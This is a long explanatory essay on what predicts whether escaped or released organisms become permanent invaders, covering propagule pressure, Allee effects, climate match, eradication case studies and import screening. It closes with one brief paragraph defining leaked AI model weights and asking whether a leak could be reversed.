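# What predicted which escaped laboratory and commercial organisms became permanent invaders, and what this implies for leaked AI model weights

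## What does it mean for an escaped organism to become permanent?

Budgerigars, small Australian parrots often kept as pets in Britain, sometimes escape and soon die. American mink, which fur farmers brought to Britain in the late 1920s, were breeding in the wild by 1956, and people are still trapping them seventy years later.

Invasion biology is the study of what happens when people move a species beyond its natural range, on purpose or by accident. Most of these introductions probably leave no lasting population, but a minority leave one that nobody manages to remove, and the damage can be heavy. Mink have made the water vole, a riverbank rodent, the fastest-declining mammal in Great Britain, according to the *National framework for action towards the eradication of American mink in England* (2026), a shared plan for government bodies, charities and landowners. A narrower question within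 the field is why some organisms that escaped from laboratories, farms and trades died out, why people could remove others, and why the rest are still there.

### From captivity to spread

*A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard description of the process, dividing it into four stages: transport, introduction, establishment and spread. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, follows the same scheme in its glossary entry *invasion stages*. The organism has to pass barriers between the stages. People carry it beyond its native range, and it escapes from captivity or cultivation. It then has to survive, breed, disperse and cope with places less and less like the one where it escaped. For an escaped organism, the relevant part of the process starts with captivity, so the stages become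 captivity, escape, establishment and spread.

An organism can fail at any of these points, and the budgerigar has failed at several. Escaped birds do not survive long in Britain. A free-flying flock lived and bred on Tresco, in the Isles of Scilly, from 1972 to 1975, but apparently only because people gave it food and shelter. In Florida the birds multiplied and spread quite widely, then declined for unknown reasons, a pattern biologists call boom and bust. A species can also establish itself in a place where an earlier introduction failed. Blackburn and colleagues give the examples of starlings in New York and pines in the South African shrubland called fynbos.

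A released population is established once it sustains itself by breeding, without further releases. A population can breed every year and still die out if its losses in bad years outweigh its gains in good ones. Blackburn and colleagues therefore state the condition for establishment in terms of the long-run growth rate, taken as a geometric mean because the effects of good and bad years multiply. Suppose a population alternates between doubling in a good year and falling to 40 per cent of its size in a bad one. The ordinary average of 2 and 0.4 is 1.2, which suggests growth, but the population shrinks by a fifth every two years because 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

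Plant-health officials use terms that depend more openly on forecasts. The IPPC Secretariat's *Explanatory document on ISPM 5 (Glossary of Phytosanitary Terms)* (2025), an annotated vocabulary for the international treaty on plant pests, defines establishment as perpetuation "for the foreseeable future". It uses a separate term, incursion, for an isolated, recently detected population that officials expect to survive for now but have not confirmed as established.

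Researchers explain why some releases take hold and others don't by looking at the species, the place and the release itself. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) treats propagule pressure, which describes the release, as the combination of how many individuals people release at a time (propagule size) and how many separate releases there are (propagule number). A hundred fish from one torn net and ten fish from each of ten small leaks therefore give the same total. Climate match is the similarity between the climate of an organism's existing range and the climate where it is released. An Allee effect is a fall in survival or breeding when a population is very small, for example because mates cannot find each other. It is one reason a handful of escapees can die out in good habitat.

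### Eradication, containment and suppression

Eradication means removing every individual from a defined area that receives no new ones from outside. Managers in California eradicated *Caulerpa taxifolia*, an invasive marine alga, by covering the growth and treating it with chemicals. *A proposed unified framework to describe the management of biological invasions* (Robertson, Mill and colleagues, 2020) uses that case as its example and contrasts it with suppression, which reduces numbers without removing every individual. In Italy, trappers and hunters suppress the coypu, a large South American rodent, over wide areas. Breeding animals remain after each round, so the work usually has no end date.

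Containment means keeping an organism inside a boundary, without necessarily removing what is already there. Mink trappers, for example, set a line of traps around part of eastern England to stop animals walking in from the surrounding counties. The word is also commonly used for keeping an organism securely in a cage, tank or laboratory. That fits the definition too, but it is a very different job because the boundary is a built wall rather than a line across open country.

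Each of these terms applies to a specific area. Clearing a species out of one lake is eradication for the lake but, as Robertson and colleagues observe, only suppression for the country. Some cases fall between the two. In north-east Scotland, trappers removed the breeding mink, but mink remained on neighbouring land, so the trappers have to keep catching new arrivals. The English plan calls a similar condition "functional eradication", meaning no breeding population and no sign of mink except an occasional arrival from outside.

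Which of these goals is realistic depends partly on time. Detection lag is the time between an escape and the first recognition that the organism is living in the wild. Response lag is the time between detection and the start of serious removal. *Unified system describing factors related to the eradication of an alien plant species* (Galera et al., 2022) lists a single "reaction time", which runs from either arrival or detection to the start of a campaign. Separating the two lags is more useful because better surveillance shortens the detection lag, while shortening the response lag takes a decision and a budget. Both lags use up the eradication window, the period after an escape in which eradication is still feasible. This window can be long, and many successful eradications removed species, particularly mammals, that had been present for a long time.

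### Why "permanent" is a judgement

An escaped organism is permanent when it is established and no programme that anyone has tried or could realistically fund can remove it. Biology only partly determines whether removal is possible. Galera and colleagues gathered 24 factors that affect whether people can eradicate an alien plant. Seven describe the location, seven the species and one the risk of reinvasion. The other nine concern people: what they know, how fast they react, whether funding lasts until the work is finished, whether agencies cooperate, and whether the public wants the species gone.

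Whether an invader seems permanent can change even when the animal does not, as happened with American mink in England. For decades managers thought national eradication unfeasible, so they trapped locally to protect water voles and nesting birds. When funding ran short, trapping declined and the mink came back. Between 2021 and 2024, the Waterlife Recovery Trust, a charity, ran a trial in East Anglia. Professionally supervised volunteers set cage traps on floating rafts, with electronic devices that alerted them when a trap door shut. *Landscape-scale eradication of American mink* (Martin and Baker, 2026) reports functional eradication across 5,853 square kilometres within three years. The number of mink per 1,000 trap-nights fell by 73 to 100 per cent from one year to the next.

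An Allee effect seems to have helped the trappers eliminate that population. None of the last ten females caught in summer showed any sign of breeding, though they would normally have been pregnant or nursing then. Males had become scarce, and the simplest explanation is that the females met no mate during their short receptive period. The three-year figure makes the method look somewhat better than it was, because years of lighter trapping had already reduced the number of mink.

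Labour seems to have been the main obstacle in the past. *The large‐scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe* reviewed programmes spanning eleven decades and found no sign that employed trappers had become more efficient. They still walked round checking traps every day, and their wages made up most of the cost. Volunteers reduce the wage bill, and traps that send an alert when they catch an animal save many of the visits.

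The *National framework for action towards the eradication of American mink in England* now sets a target of no mink in England by 2035. That target is still a long way off, as the trust's operation covers 35 per cent of the country, no central fund pays for a national programme, and mink can return from Wales or Scotland unless trappers there keep pace. Calling English mink permanent was fair twenty years ago and is doubtful today, but it could become fair again if the money stops.

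By contrast, Robertson and colleagues think complete eradication of mink in Iceland is unlikely to be feasible, and cite an estimate of more than $21 million in subsidies to mink hunters there since 1958. They partly blame the vocabulary of Icelandic law, which has one word for eradication and a single other word, *stjórnun*, for every kind of intervention. The state has therefore paid for local suppression without having to specify what the payments were meant to achieve.

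### Escape, release and distribution

People use "escape" loosely. In an accidental escape, the organism gets past a barrier meant to contain it. In a deliberate release, the keeper frees unwanted stock, perhaps because a business is closing or a pet has grown too large. In authorised distribution, someone with the right to do so hands out the organism or puts it into the landscape. Organisms can also be stolen, and Australian zoos have lost animals through both theft and escape.

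Australia's campaign against *Mimosa pigra*, an invasive shrub, is an example of authorised distribution. Scientists formally assessed at least 45 species as possible natural enemies of the plant, tested 32 of them in quarantine in Australia and released 14. *Temnocerus debilis* never left quarantine because the application to release it failed. Scientists released *Sibinia fastigiata* repeatedly, but it never established a population. A third insect, *Carmenta mimosa*, generally disperses slowly, but it had almost reached the limits of the shrub's range by 2004 because people kept moving it to new sites.

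Accounts of an escape can easily leave out that people also distributed the organism. Distribution increases both the number of individuals released and the number of releases, and it tends to put organisms where someone expects them to do well. If a population attributed to a single escape also came from stock that people discarded or gave away, the case overstates what a single escape can do. This may be true of some of the best-known examples, including the African clawed frog and the Africanized bee, because people seem to have released or passed on some of the stock as well as losing some by accident.

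### The failures nobody wrote down

Failed escapes are seldom recorded, because a few foreign frogs that die in a ditch over the winter are much harder to notice than a pond full of them. *Introduction pathway and climate trump ecology and life history as predictors of establishment success in alien frogs and toads* (2012), a statistical comparison of amphibian introductions, says that its data are biased towards successes, especially for unintentional releases, and describes this as a universal problem in comparative work on invasive species. Such data will therefore tend to overstate how often accidental releases lead to established populations.

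Nobody knows how many failures are missing, but *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa* (2026) gives a hint. It covers native species moving into new patches of habitat, where researchers could observe failures as they happened. About 80 per cent of those colonisations failed, even though the new patches ought to suit native species better than a foreign country suits an escaped organism.

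Missing records of failed escapes can distort the apparent effect of escape size. Suppose 4 of 80 small escapes and 10 of 20 large ones establish, giving true success rates of 5 per cent and 50 per cent. If the records include every success and every large failure, but only a quarter of the 76 small failures, small escapes appear to succeed 4 times in 23, or 17 per cent. The tenfold difference in success rates then shrinks to about threefold. If the same fraction of failures were missing for small and large escapes, the overall success rate would still appear too high, but the odds ratio between large and small escapes would be correct.

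Founder counts can mislead in the same direction. *Successful population establishment from small introductions appears to be less common than believed* (2016) warns that historical records often give the minimum number released, which later analysts treat as the actual number. A population credited to two animals may therefore have had twenty founders.

Blackburn and colleagues recommend comparing successes only with failures at the same stage. To learn what lets escaped frogs establish a population, researchers should compare those that did with escaped frogs that died out, not with frogs that stayed in their tanks. Many of the usable records of failure come from deliberate introductions, because the organisers often kept count. But the organisers also chose species they hoped would thrive, so their results apply to accidental escapes only with some caution.

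### Leaked model weights

People now ask a similar question about AI model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for download, and these models are called open-weight models. Others keep their weights private, and a weight leak is the spread of weights beyond those the developer authorised, whether through theft, an insider or a recipient. Copying the file is easy and leaves the original intact, so recovering one copy does not remove the others, and the developer may not know how many there are. But the file does nothing until someone supplies the machines, electricity and effort to run it, so it is debatable whether a leak could ever be reversed.

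## Did the number and size of releases predict establishment?

Large releases establish more often than small ones, in historical records and in experiments. This finding is fairly secure, though two biologists have disputed it for birds, which have some of the best records. It is harder to say how strong the effect is outside the laboratory, or whether a hundred animals released together are more likely to establish than a hundred released a few at a time.

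### From one individual to many

The simplest model assumes that each released individual has the same probability, p, of founding a lasting population, independently of the others. Each individual fails with probability 1 − p, so all N fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and the release succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. *Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Establishment Risk*, a chapter of a US National Academies report on organisms in ships' ballast water, sets out this derivation.

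Suppose, for illustration, that each individual has a 5 per cent chance of establishing a population (p = 0.05). The chance that at least one of five succeeds is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. For 26, the usual count of honeybee swarms in the escape that led to the Africanized bee, it is 74 per cent. For 100 it is 99 per cent, so most of the gain comes from the first few dozen.

The chance that an animal's descendants will persist, p, depends on both the species and the place. It is much smaller than the chance that the animal survives its first week. In a poor location where p is 0.001, 100 animals establish a population about 10 per cent of the time, and 1,000 animals do so about 63 per cent of the time. Where the climate prevents a population from persisting, p is zero and releasing more animals makes no difference.

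Individuals often don't succeed or fail independently. Under an Allee effect, each animal's chances of success depend on how many others are present, partly because mates can be scarce in small groups. *The spread of non‐native species*, a 2025 review, adds that small groups may be worse at finding food or defending themselves, and that males may pair with a more common species when females of their own are rare.

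To include an Allee effect, the National Academies rewrite the formula as 1 − exp(−αN), where α is −ln(1 − p), and then raise N to a power c. The probability of establishment becomes 1 − exp(−αNᶜ). Setting c to 1 gives the original formula. If c is greater than 1, the curve starts almost flat, steepens and then levels off in an S shape. The table compares the earlier example with an Allee curve in which c is 2 and α is chosen so that the two curves meet at 26 individuals.

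| Individuals released | Chance of establishment, no Allee effect | Chance of establishment, Allee effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 18% |
| 26 | 74% | 74% |
| 50 | 92% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | almost 100% |

The shape of the curve affects how much a keeper gains by preventing part of an escape. Cutting an escape from 10 animals to 5 reduces the risk of establishment by a bit less than half without an Allee effect, and by nearly three-quarters with one. Cutting it from 100 to 50 reduces the risk very little in either case.

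The National Academies acknowledge that Allee effects are hard to demonstrate in the field, but they describe a model, based on laboratory measurements, in which predators alone produced the S shape. The prey were water fleas and the predators were midge larvae. A larva takes time to handle each flea it catches, which limits how many it can eat, so a large group of fleas loses a smaller share of its members than a small group does.

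### One large release or several small ones

In the simple formula, only the total number of animals released matters. Five releases of 20 animals all fail with probability (0.95²⁰)⁵, or 0.95¹⁰⁰, the same as for one release of 100. If the pattern of releases affects the outcome, it must be because animals released together help each other or are exposed to the same chance events.

A large release protects a new population against accidents that happen to individuals. Four escaped animals may all be male, or a heron may eat all four before they breed, but neither is likely to happen to a hundred. A hard frost or an unsuitable pond, however, can kill a hundred animals as easily as four. Repeated releases reduce that risk by spreading the animals over several years or sites. The ecologist Daniel Simberloff gave this explanation of the two components of propagule pressure, the size and number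 of releases, in a 2009 review.

When the total number of organisms is fixed, more releases mean smaller ones, so increasing one kind of protection reduces the other. Suppose that each year has a 50 per cent chance of killing all new arrivals, and that the Allee curve in the table applies in the good years. A single release of 100 succeeds half the time. Five releases of 20, far enough apart that each succeeds or fails independently, give an 80 per cent chance that at least one will establish. Splitting the 100 into 25 releases of four lowers the chance to 32 per cent because each group is too small.

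Simulations in *Pace and parity predict the short‐term persistence of small plant populations* (2024) partly fit this account. A standard increase in the number of founders cut the odds of extinction by 78 per cent when only births and deaths varied by chance, and by 68 per cent when only the environment did, so having more founders protected somewhat less against bad years. But the same increase cut the odds by about 90 per cent when both varied.

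Releases at one site can also reinforce each other, which the example of the hundred animals leaves out. Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018), in *Parsing propagule pressure*, tested this with 842 populations of flour beetles, which they moved from wheat flour to corn flour, a much poorer food. Each population received 20 founders, either all at once, 10 in each of two generations, five in each of four, or four in each of five. By the seventh generation, about 98 per cent of the populations with five small releases were established, compared with about 80 per cent of those with one or two larger ones.

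Timing explains part of that gap. Populations founded by five releases had only three generations to die out after the last arrivals, while those founded by one release had seven. When Koontz and colleagues compared populations three generations after their final release, they could no longer detect a difference between the two groups. Later releases did rescue some populations, though. Of the 602 that received more than one release, 104 died out at least once and started again when more beetles arrived.

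The experiment gives little support to the idea that repeated releases help by spreading risk over good and bad years. Random changes in flour quality had no detectable effect on establishment by the seventh generation, but the changes were mild, and a catastrophe might have given a different result. The females had also mated before release, so a very small release was less of a handicap than it would be for an animal that has to find a mate.

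Other experiments gave conflicting results. Koontz and colleagues cite one on *Hemimysis anomala*, a small shrimp-like crustacean, in which a single large introduction survived better than several small ones with the same total number of animals. They also cite one on Pacific oysters in which several small introductions led to 65 per cent more oysters than one large one. The strength of the Allee effect may explain some of this conflict. In one set of simulations they describe, several small introductions did better until the modellers added an Allee effect, after which fewer, larger introductions did better.

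### What the pooled studies found

Much of the early evidence comes from birds, because the people who introduced them often recorded how many they released. *Lessons from the establishment of exotic species* (2005) pooled regional studies of bird introductions and compared the factors researchers had used to explain success. Features of the individual release, such as the number of birds, predicted establishment most consistently.

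A year later Colautti, Grigorovich and MacIsaac proposed propagule pressure as a "null model for biological invasions". A null model is an explanation that researchers should rule out before turning to a more elaborate one. Suppose the bird species that established in some country lay more eggs than those that failed. The eggs may explain the difference, but if people also released ten times as many birds of each successful species, the number released may be enough to explain it.

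In a 2018 meta-analysis, Cassey and colleagues tested how general the effect was. They kept 56 of about 3,000 papers, which reported 96 statistical relationships between propagule pressure and establishment. Of these, 61 concerned vertebrates, 25 invertebrates and only 10 plants. They converted each result to Fisher's z, a standard scale for comparing correlations. The average was 0.47 (95 per cent credible interval 0.34 to 0.59), equivalent to a moderate ordinary correlation of about 0.44.

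The size of the effect did not depend on whether a study covered field plots or the whole world, or on whether it used experiments, historical counts, or a substitute such as the number of nineteenth-century catalogues that sold a plant. Cassey and colleagues found no sign of publication bias. The effect was weaker in plants, perhaps because many plants can spread without a partner. It was also weaker in analyses that included other explanations alongside propagule pressure, so the effect in simpler analyses may partly reflect those other factors.

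The experiments are the best evidence because the researchers set the number of founders in each population, so poor records can't distort it and early success can't have prompted extra releases. In the eleven experimental studies with usable raw data, a tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment by 11.1 (interval 7.0 to 18.5). If 10 founders had a 10 per cent chance of establishing, 100 founders would have a 55 per cent chance. Success rose most steeply between 10 and 100 individuals, and Cassey and colleagues conclude that managers should aim to keep releases below 10 individuals, and preferably at zero.

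However, the experiments counted a population as established if it was still alive after a fixed period of more than one generation, which is a much weaker standard than permanence. Animals in the wild also scatter, so a release of fifty may soon become several groups of five. For that reason, the National Academies expect establishment to be much less likely in the wild than in contained experiments.

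The meta-analysis does not settle whether the size or the number of releases matters more. Of the 70 relationships based on direct counts, 56 used the number of individuals and only 14 used the number of separate releases. Cassey and colleagues found no difference between the two groups, but there may have been too little data to detect one.

### The dispute over birds

Eight of the pooled studies used overlapping records of birds and other animals released in New Zealand by acclimatisation societies, which were clubs for importing foreign species. An effect found only there would not support the general claim. The New Zealand effect was larger than the overall average, at 0.74, but its interval (0.48 to 0.99) overlapped the interval for that average.

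Even accurate release records might not show that large releases helped birds establish. Moulton (2014) asked whether people had instead released more birds because the first ones were doing well. Researchers also disputed the records themselves. According to Pipek (2015), most of the supposedly new information on New Zealand releases that Moulton and another critic had published was incorrect.

The broadest challenge came from Moulton and Cropper (2019), in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*. They reanalysed a published database with 832 records of introductions that included the number of birds. As an alternative explanation, they offered what they call the Anna Karenina principle. An introduction must overcome every obstacle to succeed, so different introductions can fail for different reasons, and having too few birds is only one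 of them.

Their first test covered the 227 smallest releases, of two to ten birds. About 28 per cent succeeded, and the success rate did not rise with the number of birds. They then sorted all 832 records into 38 size classes, calculated a success rate for each class and again found no significant relationship. Combining their classes into four broader ones gives these figures:

| Birds released | Records | Established |
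|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | 227 | 28% |
| 11–100 | 308 | 34% |
| about 101–1,000 | 202 | 51% |
| more than about 1,000 | 95 | 40% |

Success rises through the first three rows and falls in the last, so Moulton and Cropper had some reason for their doubts. But they also mention that a regression on the individual records, without size classes, gave a significant positive slope. They set it aside because the records mixed so many species, places and periods.

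Ecologists who had already worked on these data replied in the same journal in 2020 with *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*. They argued that two to ten birds is too narrow a range to show an effect of release size, since nearly all releases of that size are on the flat part of the S-shaped curve. The effect appeared when they extended the range to 49 birds.

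Their criticism of the second test was more serious. The 38 classes contained anything from 4 to 227 records, and a success rate based on 227 records should count for far more than one based on four. For the largest class, Moulton and Cropper had drawn an uncertainty range from below zero to almost 100 per cent, when the correct range was 23 to 34 per cent. Using the same 38 classes but weighting them properly, the ecologists found that releasing ten times as many birds multiplied the odds of success by about 1.3, a small but statistically clear effect.

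The figure rose to about 1.4 when they analysed the individual records, and to about 2.6 when they also allowed for differences between bird families, orders and locations. Game birds such as pheasants probably explain much of the change. People released them in very large numbers, but they established less often than other birds did at the same release size. Pooling all the species therefore puts many poor colonists among the largest releases, which would also explain the drop in the last row of the table. The relationship between release size and establishment held among game birds alone and among all the other birds.

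The ecologists are therefore right about the statistics, and the database supports the relationship that Moulton and Cropper said it did not. Moulton and Cropper have a better case about how to interpret the numbers. One record lists a release of 4,114,235 common pheasants, far more than were needed to find out whether the species could survive. Managers often added game birds to populations that had already established, so a total like this is weak evidence of how many founders a population needs.

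The reply answers this objection with earlier work by some of the same ecologists. They had found that early success did not consistently lead to further releases, and that the number of birds predicted success even when people had released them all at once. The experiments are stronger evidence because early success could not have influenced the number of founders in them.

Still, the effect is much weaker in birds than in the experiments. Ten times as many founders multiplied the odds of establishment by 2.6 in birds and by 11 in the experiments. Errors in the historical counts and unrecorded differences between releases would both weaken the apparent effect. In the full bird model, the number released accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Adding the differences between families, orders and locations raised that to 48 per cent. Knowing how many birds had escaped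 would therefore help an official predict the outcome somewhat, but knowing which bird it was and where it had escaped would help much more.

Both sides cite a 2019 analysis of bird introductions worldwide by Redding and colleagues. The number of birds released, a measure of propagule pressure, explained establishment better than any other single variable. However, the characteristics of the location explained more when taken together. Whether propagule pressure counts as the main cause therefore depends on whether it is compared with those characteristics individually or as a group.

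### Newer evidence and small escapes

Recent work fits this more modest view. In 2025 *Synergistic Effects of Microenvironmental Heterogeneity and Propagule Pressure Drive the Adaptive Expansion* reported that propagule pressure was the strongest predictor of establishment in a test on an invasive wetland plant in an arid region. Sowing more seed, which raises N in the formula, partly made up for the lack of water higher up the slopes, which lowers p.

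*Herping the African Continent*, a 2026 review of alien reptiles and amphibians in sub-Saharan Africa, suggests that low numbers can be the main reason most animals that escape from terraria fail to establish. But it adds that no number will be enough where the climate and habitat are unsuitable, as with the green iguana in southern Africa.

Small escapes sometimes succeed. In 1905 five muskrats, large water-dwelling rodents, escaped from a farm near Prague, and within three decades muskrats had invaded all of Europe, according to *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* (2025). The paper describes such species as spreading against all odds, which seems too strong. Even if each animal had only a 5 per cent chance of founding a population, about one in every four or five escapes of this size would succeed. Historians of invasions seldom hear about the escapes that fail. The count of five may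 also be too low, as founder counts often are.

The number released appears to matter less once a population has established. *Human activity drives establishment, but not invasion, of non-native plants on islands* found that islands with more land under human use had more established alien plants, but not more invasive ones. The study treats land use as a likely stand-in for the number of introductions, so this is indirect evidence that the size of an escape poorly predicts how far the organism will spread.

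### When one animal is enough

The marbled crayfish, *Procambarus virginalis*, is the limiting case because a single animal can start a population. It first appeared in the German aquarium trade in 1995, and every animal is a female that produces copies of herself from unfertilised eggs. *Dnmt1 mediates epigenetic restriction of invasive traits in clonal crayfish* (Diaz-Larrosa, Carneiro and colleagues, 2026) still describes the world population as a single clone. Because an escaped crayfish doesn't need a mate, the most familiar cause of an Allee effect is absent, and the simple formula should fit fairly well. When one animal escapes (N = 1), the chance of establishment is p.

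That chance is probably high for this species, but less than 100 per cent. *Genome analysis of the monoclonal marbled crayfish reveals genetic separation* (Maiakovska, Andriantsoa and colleagues, 2021) surveyed reports of the animal in Europe and confirmed 15 stable populations in nine countries, but also found reports of single animals or small groups that appeared only briefly. Although a marbled crayfish needs no mate, she can still freeze or be eaten by a fish before her eggs hatch.

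Those that survive can multiply quickly. In Germany's nine-hectare Lake Reilingen, Maiakovska and colleagues caught 394 crayfish in 18 traps over ten days. From this and further sampling, they estimated a population of about 192,000, though with a standard error of 67,000 because small crayfish are hard to count. Their model showed that a population growing exponentially would need 3.7 years to accumulate the genetic variation they estimated for the lake.

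A single marbled crayfish is enough to start a wild population, but nobody seems to have seen one do it. Biologists generally assume that people released the founders. Sisters from the same tank would have been almost identical genetically, so it would be very hard to tell from their descendants' DNA whether a population began with one animal or ten.

The number of separate releases has probably mattered too. Aquarium owners in many countries keep marbled crayfish, and each unwanted animal released into a pond gives the species another chance to establish. *Procambarus virginalis Lyko, 2017*, a report of the first find in Spain's inland waters, lists established populations in 17 countries and unestablished animals in four more. If a lone crayfish had a 50 per cent chance of founding a population, five separate releases of one animal would produce at least one population 97 per cent of the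 time, so keeping releases in single figures would do little to stop such a species.

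## How far could the outcome have been predicted from the species and the climate?

Officials who hear of an escape often don't know how many animals got out, but they usually know the species and what the local winters are like. From this they can rank escapes by how likely the animals are to become established, though they can seldom be sure what will happen in a particular case.

### The tens rule

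A forecast starts from the base rate, which is how often similar introductions succeed. For years biologists relied on the tens rule, which Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter set out in 1996. It holds that about 10 per cent of introduced species establish and about 10 per cent of established species become invasive, so about one introduced species in a hundred becomes invasive. The rule was based on small samples of species from a few places in Britain and Australia, according to NE CASC's *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), a research summary from a US climate centre.

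The rule fits some groups quite well. A US National Academies report estimates that 10 per cent of insect species introduced to a new range establish there. Even when scientists choose insects carefully to control pests, only about a third establish. *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach* (Peyton, Rorke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 194 of the 2,016 species that have established in Britain are invasive, just under one in ten.

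Vertebrates succeed far more often. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) covered every freshwater fish, mammal and bird species native to either continent. People had introduced only about 5 per cent of them to the other continent. About half of the introduced species established, and about half of those spread, so roughly one in four completed both steps. *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke, 2008) found that, worldwide, 79 per cent of introduced mammals and 50 per cent of introduced birds had established. Amphibians fall in the same range, with 206 successful introductions and 165 failures recorded in *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders* (Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues, 2012).

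Missing records of failure probably inflate all these figures. Counting species instead of releases can inflate them too, because a species counts as a success if any one of its releases succeeds. If each release has a 10 per cent chance of success, a species released seven times has a 52 per cent chance of at least one success. Counting by species can't be the whole explanation, though, because 722 of 1,466 separate bird introductions (49 per cent) established, according to figures in *Invasion dynamics of super invaders*.

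Some of the difference is probably real. Many foreign insects arrive as stowaways, whereas people who shipped deer or trout across an ocean usually wanted them to live. The meaning of "invasive" also varies between studies. Jeschke and Strayer use it for species that spread, while many people who cite the tens rule use it for species that do harm.

For plants, the centre's summary suggests replacing the tens rule with a "twenties rule". It describes a study of more than 12,000 species in which an average of 17 to 25 per cent of established plants had become harmful. The rate ranged from 7.2 per cent on some mainlands to 33 per cent on tropical islands. For mammals and birds, however, Jeschke found no link between success and the size of the island or continent. A forecaster therefore needs a rate specific to the group of organisms and, at least for plants, to the kind of place.

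### Fish that nobody meant to establish

Fish are a useful test because people move so many of them for reasons other than stocking rivers. Ruesink (2005), in *Global analysis of factors affecting the outcome of freshwater fish introductions*, analysed 1,424 cases in which people took a species to a country for the first time. The species established a wild population in 384 of the 506 cases (76 per cent) where people intended it to, and in 524 of the 918 cases (57 per cent) where they farmed or otherwise used the fish without stating that they wanted one.

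Ruesink attributes the gap to higher propagule pressure in the intentional introductions. That is plausible, but people who want a wild population also look for suitable lakes and rivers, which would also raise the success rate. The 57 per cent figure is more relevant to escapes. Even allowing for failures that went unrecorded, fish brought into a country for use in captivity have often established wild populations.

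Ruesink's best statistical model for predicting the outcomes used four facts: whether people intended the fish to establish, whether its family was small-bodied, whether it was an omnivore, and how many of the receiving country's fish lived nowhere else. Ruesink tested the model on 445 introductions not used to build it. It picked out a low-risk group, in which 40 per cent established, and a high-risk group, in which 90 per cent did.

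The model was therefore useful at the extremes, although a 40 per cent risk is not low. A second method, which sorted the fish with a series of yes-or-no questions, was right for 67 per cent of the test cases. Since 64 per cent of all the introductions had succeeded, predicting success every time would have been nearly as accurate.

### Climate match

An unsuitable climate can make establishment impossible. In the 2012 comparison of alien frogs and toads, climate and how the animals arrived predicted establishment better than their ecology or life history did.

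Predictions based on the climate of a species' present range can still underestimate where it could live. The painted reed frog resists drying out and can adjust to a range of temperatures. *Herping the African Continent* suggests that this may allow it to establish in South Africa's Western Cape, where conditions are drier and temperatures less stable than in its present range.

Ruesink found no link between a fish's success and the difference in latitude between its old and new countries. This is weak evidence against climate matching, because latitude is a poor substitute for climate. London and Calgary are at almost the same latitude, but a pond in Calgary freezes for months. People also rarely ship fish to places where they would obviously die, so the records may contain too few climate mismatches to show how much a mismatch reduces success.

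### Success elsewhere, fast breeding and a broad diet

A species that has already invaded other countries is more likely to invade again. *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds* found that, among birds introduced to Taiwan, 59 per cent of the 39 species with a record of invading at least two countries had established on the island, compared with 23 per cent of the other 56.

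A species' record of past invasions is an imperfect predictor of future ones. The record partly reflects how often people have moved the species, since a bird that nobody exports has no chance to invade elsewhere. It also can't help predict a species' first invasion, and Peyton and colleagues cite an estimate that a quarter of invasive species worldwide have no earlier history of invasion.

Ruesink interprets the success of small-bodied fish as a result of fast breeding, which should help a small population quickly become large enough to survive. But among the 39 well-travelled bird species in Taiwan, 81 per cent of the 21 whose largest clutch was below 5.5 eggs established, compared with 33 per cent of the 18 with larger clutches. Game birds may partly explain this, since many lay large clutches and they tend to establish poorly. With so few species, the result could also be partly chance.

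A broad diet helps because an animal that eats many things is likely to find food wherever it lands. Omnivorous fish established more often in Ruesink's data. But when biologists compared a long list of traits across several groups of animals, neither diet nor breeding speed was among the strongest predictors.

### Living with people

In *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America*, Jeschke and Strayer (2006) tested 20 factors across all 2,362 freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. The factors were propagule pressure, association with people, hunting, and 17 traits covering population size and range, diet, body size and life history. The study covered introduction, establishment and spread.

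Propagule pressure and association with people were the strongest factors across all groups and stages. The animals associated with people were domestic species, pets, and species that live around human settlements, such as house mice. People also transport these animals the most, so the association might only have reflected propagule pressure. Jeschke and Strayer allowed for the overlap between factors and still found that association with people had its own effect. A likely explanation is that people build similar farms and towns everywhere, so an animal that lives in them finds familiar habitat when it arrives.

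Similarly, in *Trait-based prediction of disease-vector mosquito invasion potential*, Pabst, Sousa and Capinha (2026) found that mosquito species adapted to breeding in human-made sites were more likely to have travelled abroad or become established there. Used tyres are one such site because they hold water, and people ship them between countries.

Some traits help a species at one stage of invasion and hinder it at another. Jeschke and Strayer found that people were much more likely to introduce game species than species nobody hunted, but game species tended to be less likely to establish and spread. Researchers who looked only at which foreign animals are now present could easily miss this.

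### Screening before import

Several governments use traits like these to decide which species people may import. Australia once admitted any plant not on a prohibited list, subject to quarantine. In 1997 it began to assess every new plant, and soon afterwards it banned all species not on a permitted list. An importer who wants to add a plant to the list must now wait for an assessment of its potential to become a weed.

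The assessor answers up to 49 questions about the plant's history, biology and undesirable traits. Most answers add or subtract a point, and an unknown scores zero. Under the thresholds in the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Weed Risk Assessment system*, officials accept a plant that scores below 1, reject one that scores above 6, and keep out anything in between until they have studied it further.

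The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Development of the Weed Risk Assessment system* cites a 2008 study in which the system rejected an average of 90 per cent of known invasive plants and accepted an average of 70 per cent of known harmless ones. It rejected the remaining harmless plants or held them for further study.

Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, doubts that tests of this kind are rigorous enough. Researchers often test a screening system on plants they already know to be weeds, which makes it hard to answer its questions impartially. They may drop species for which they lack information, although officials would find these the hardest to judge. They also tend to describe a plant as it grows in a country it has invaded, where it may be far more vigorous than at home among its natural enemies. A plant that counts as harmless today may also become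 a weed long after its introduction.

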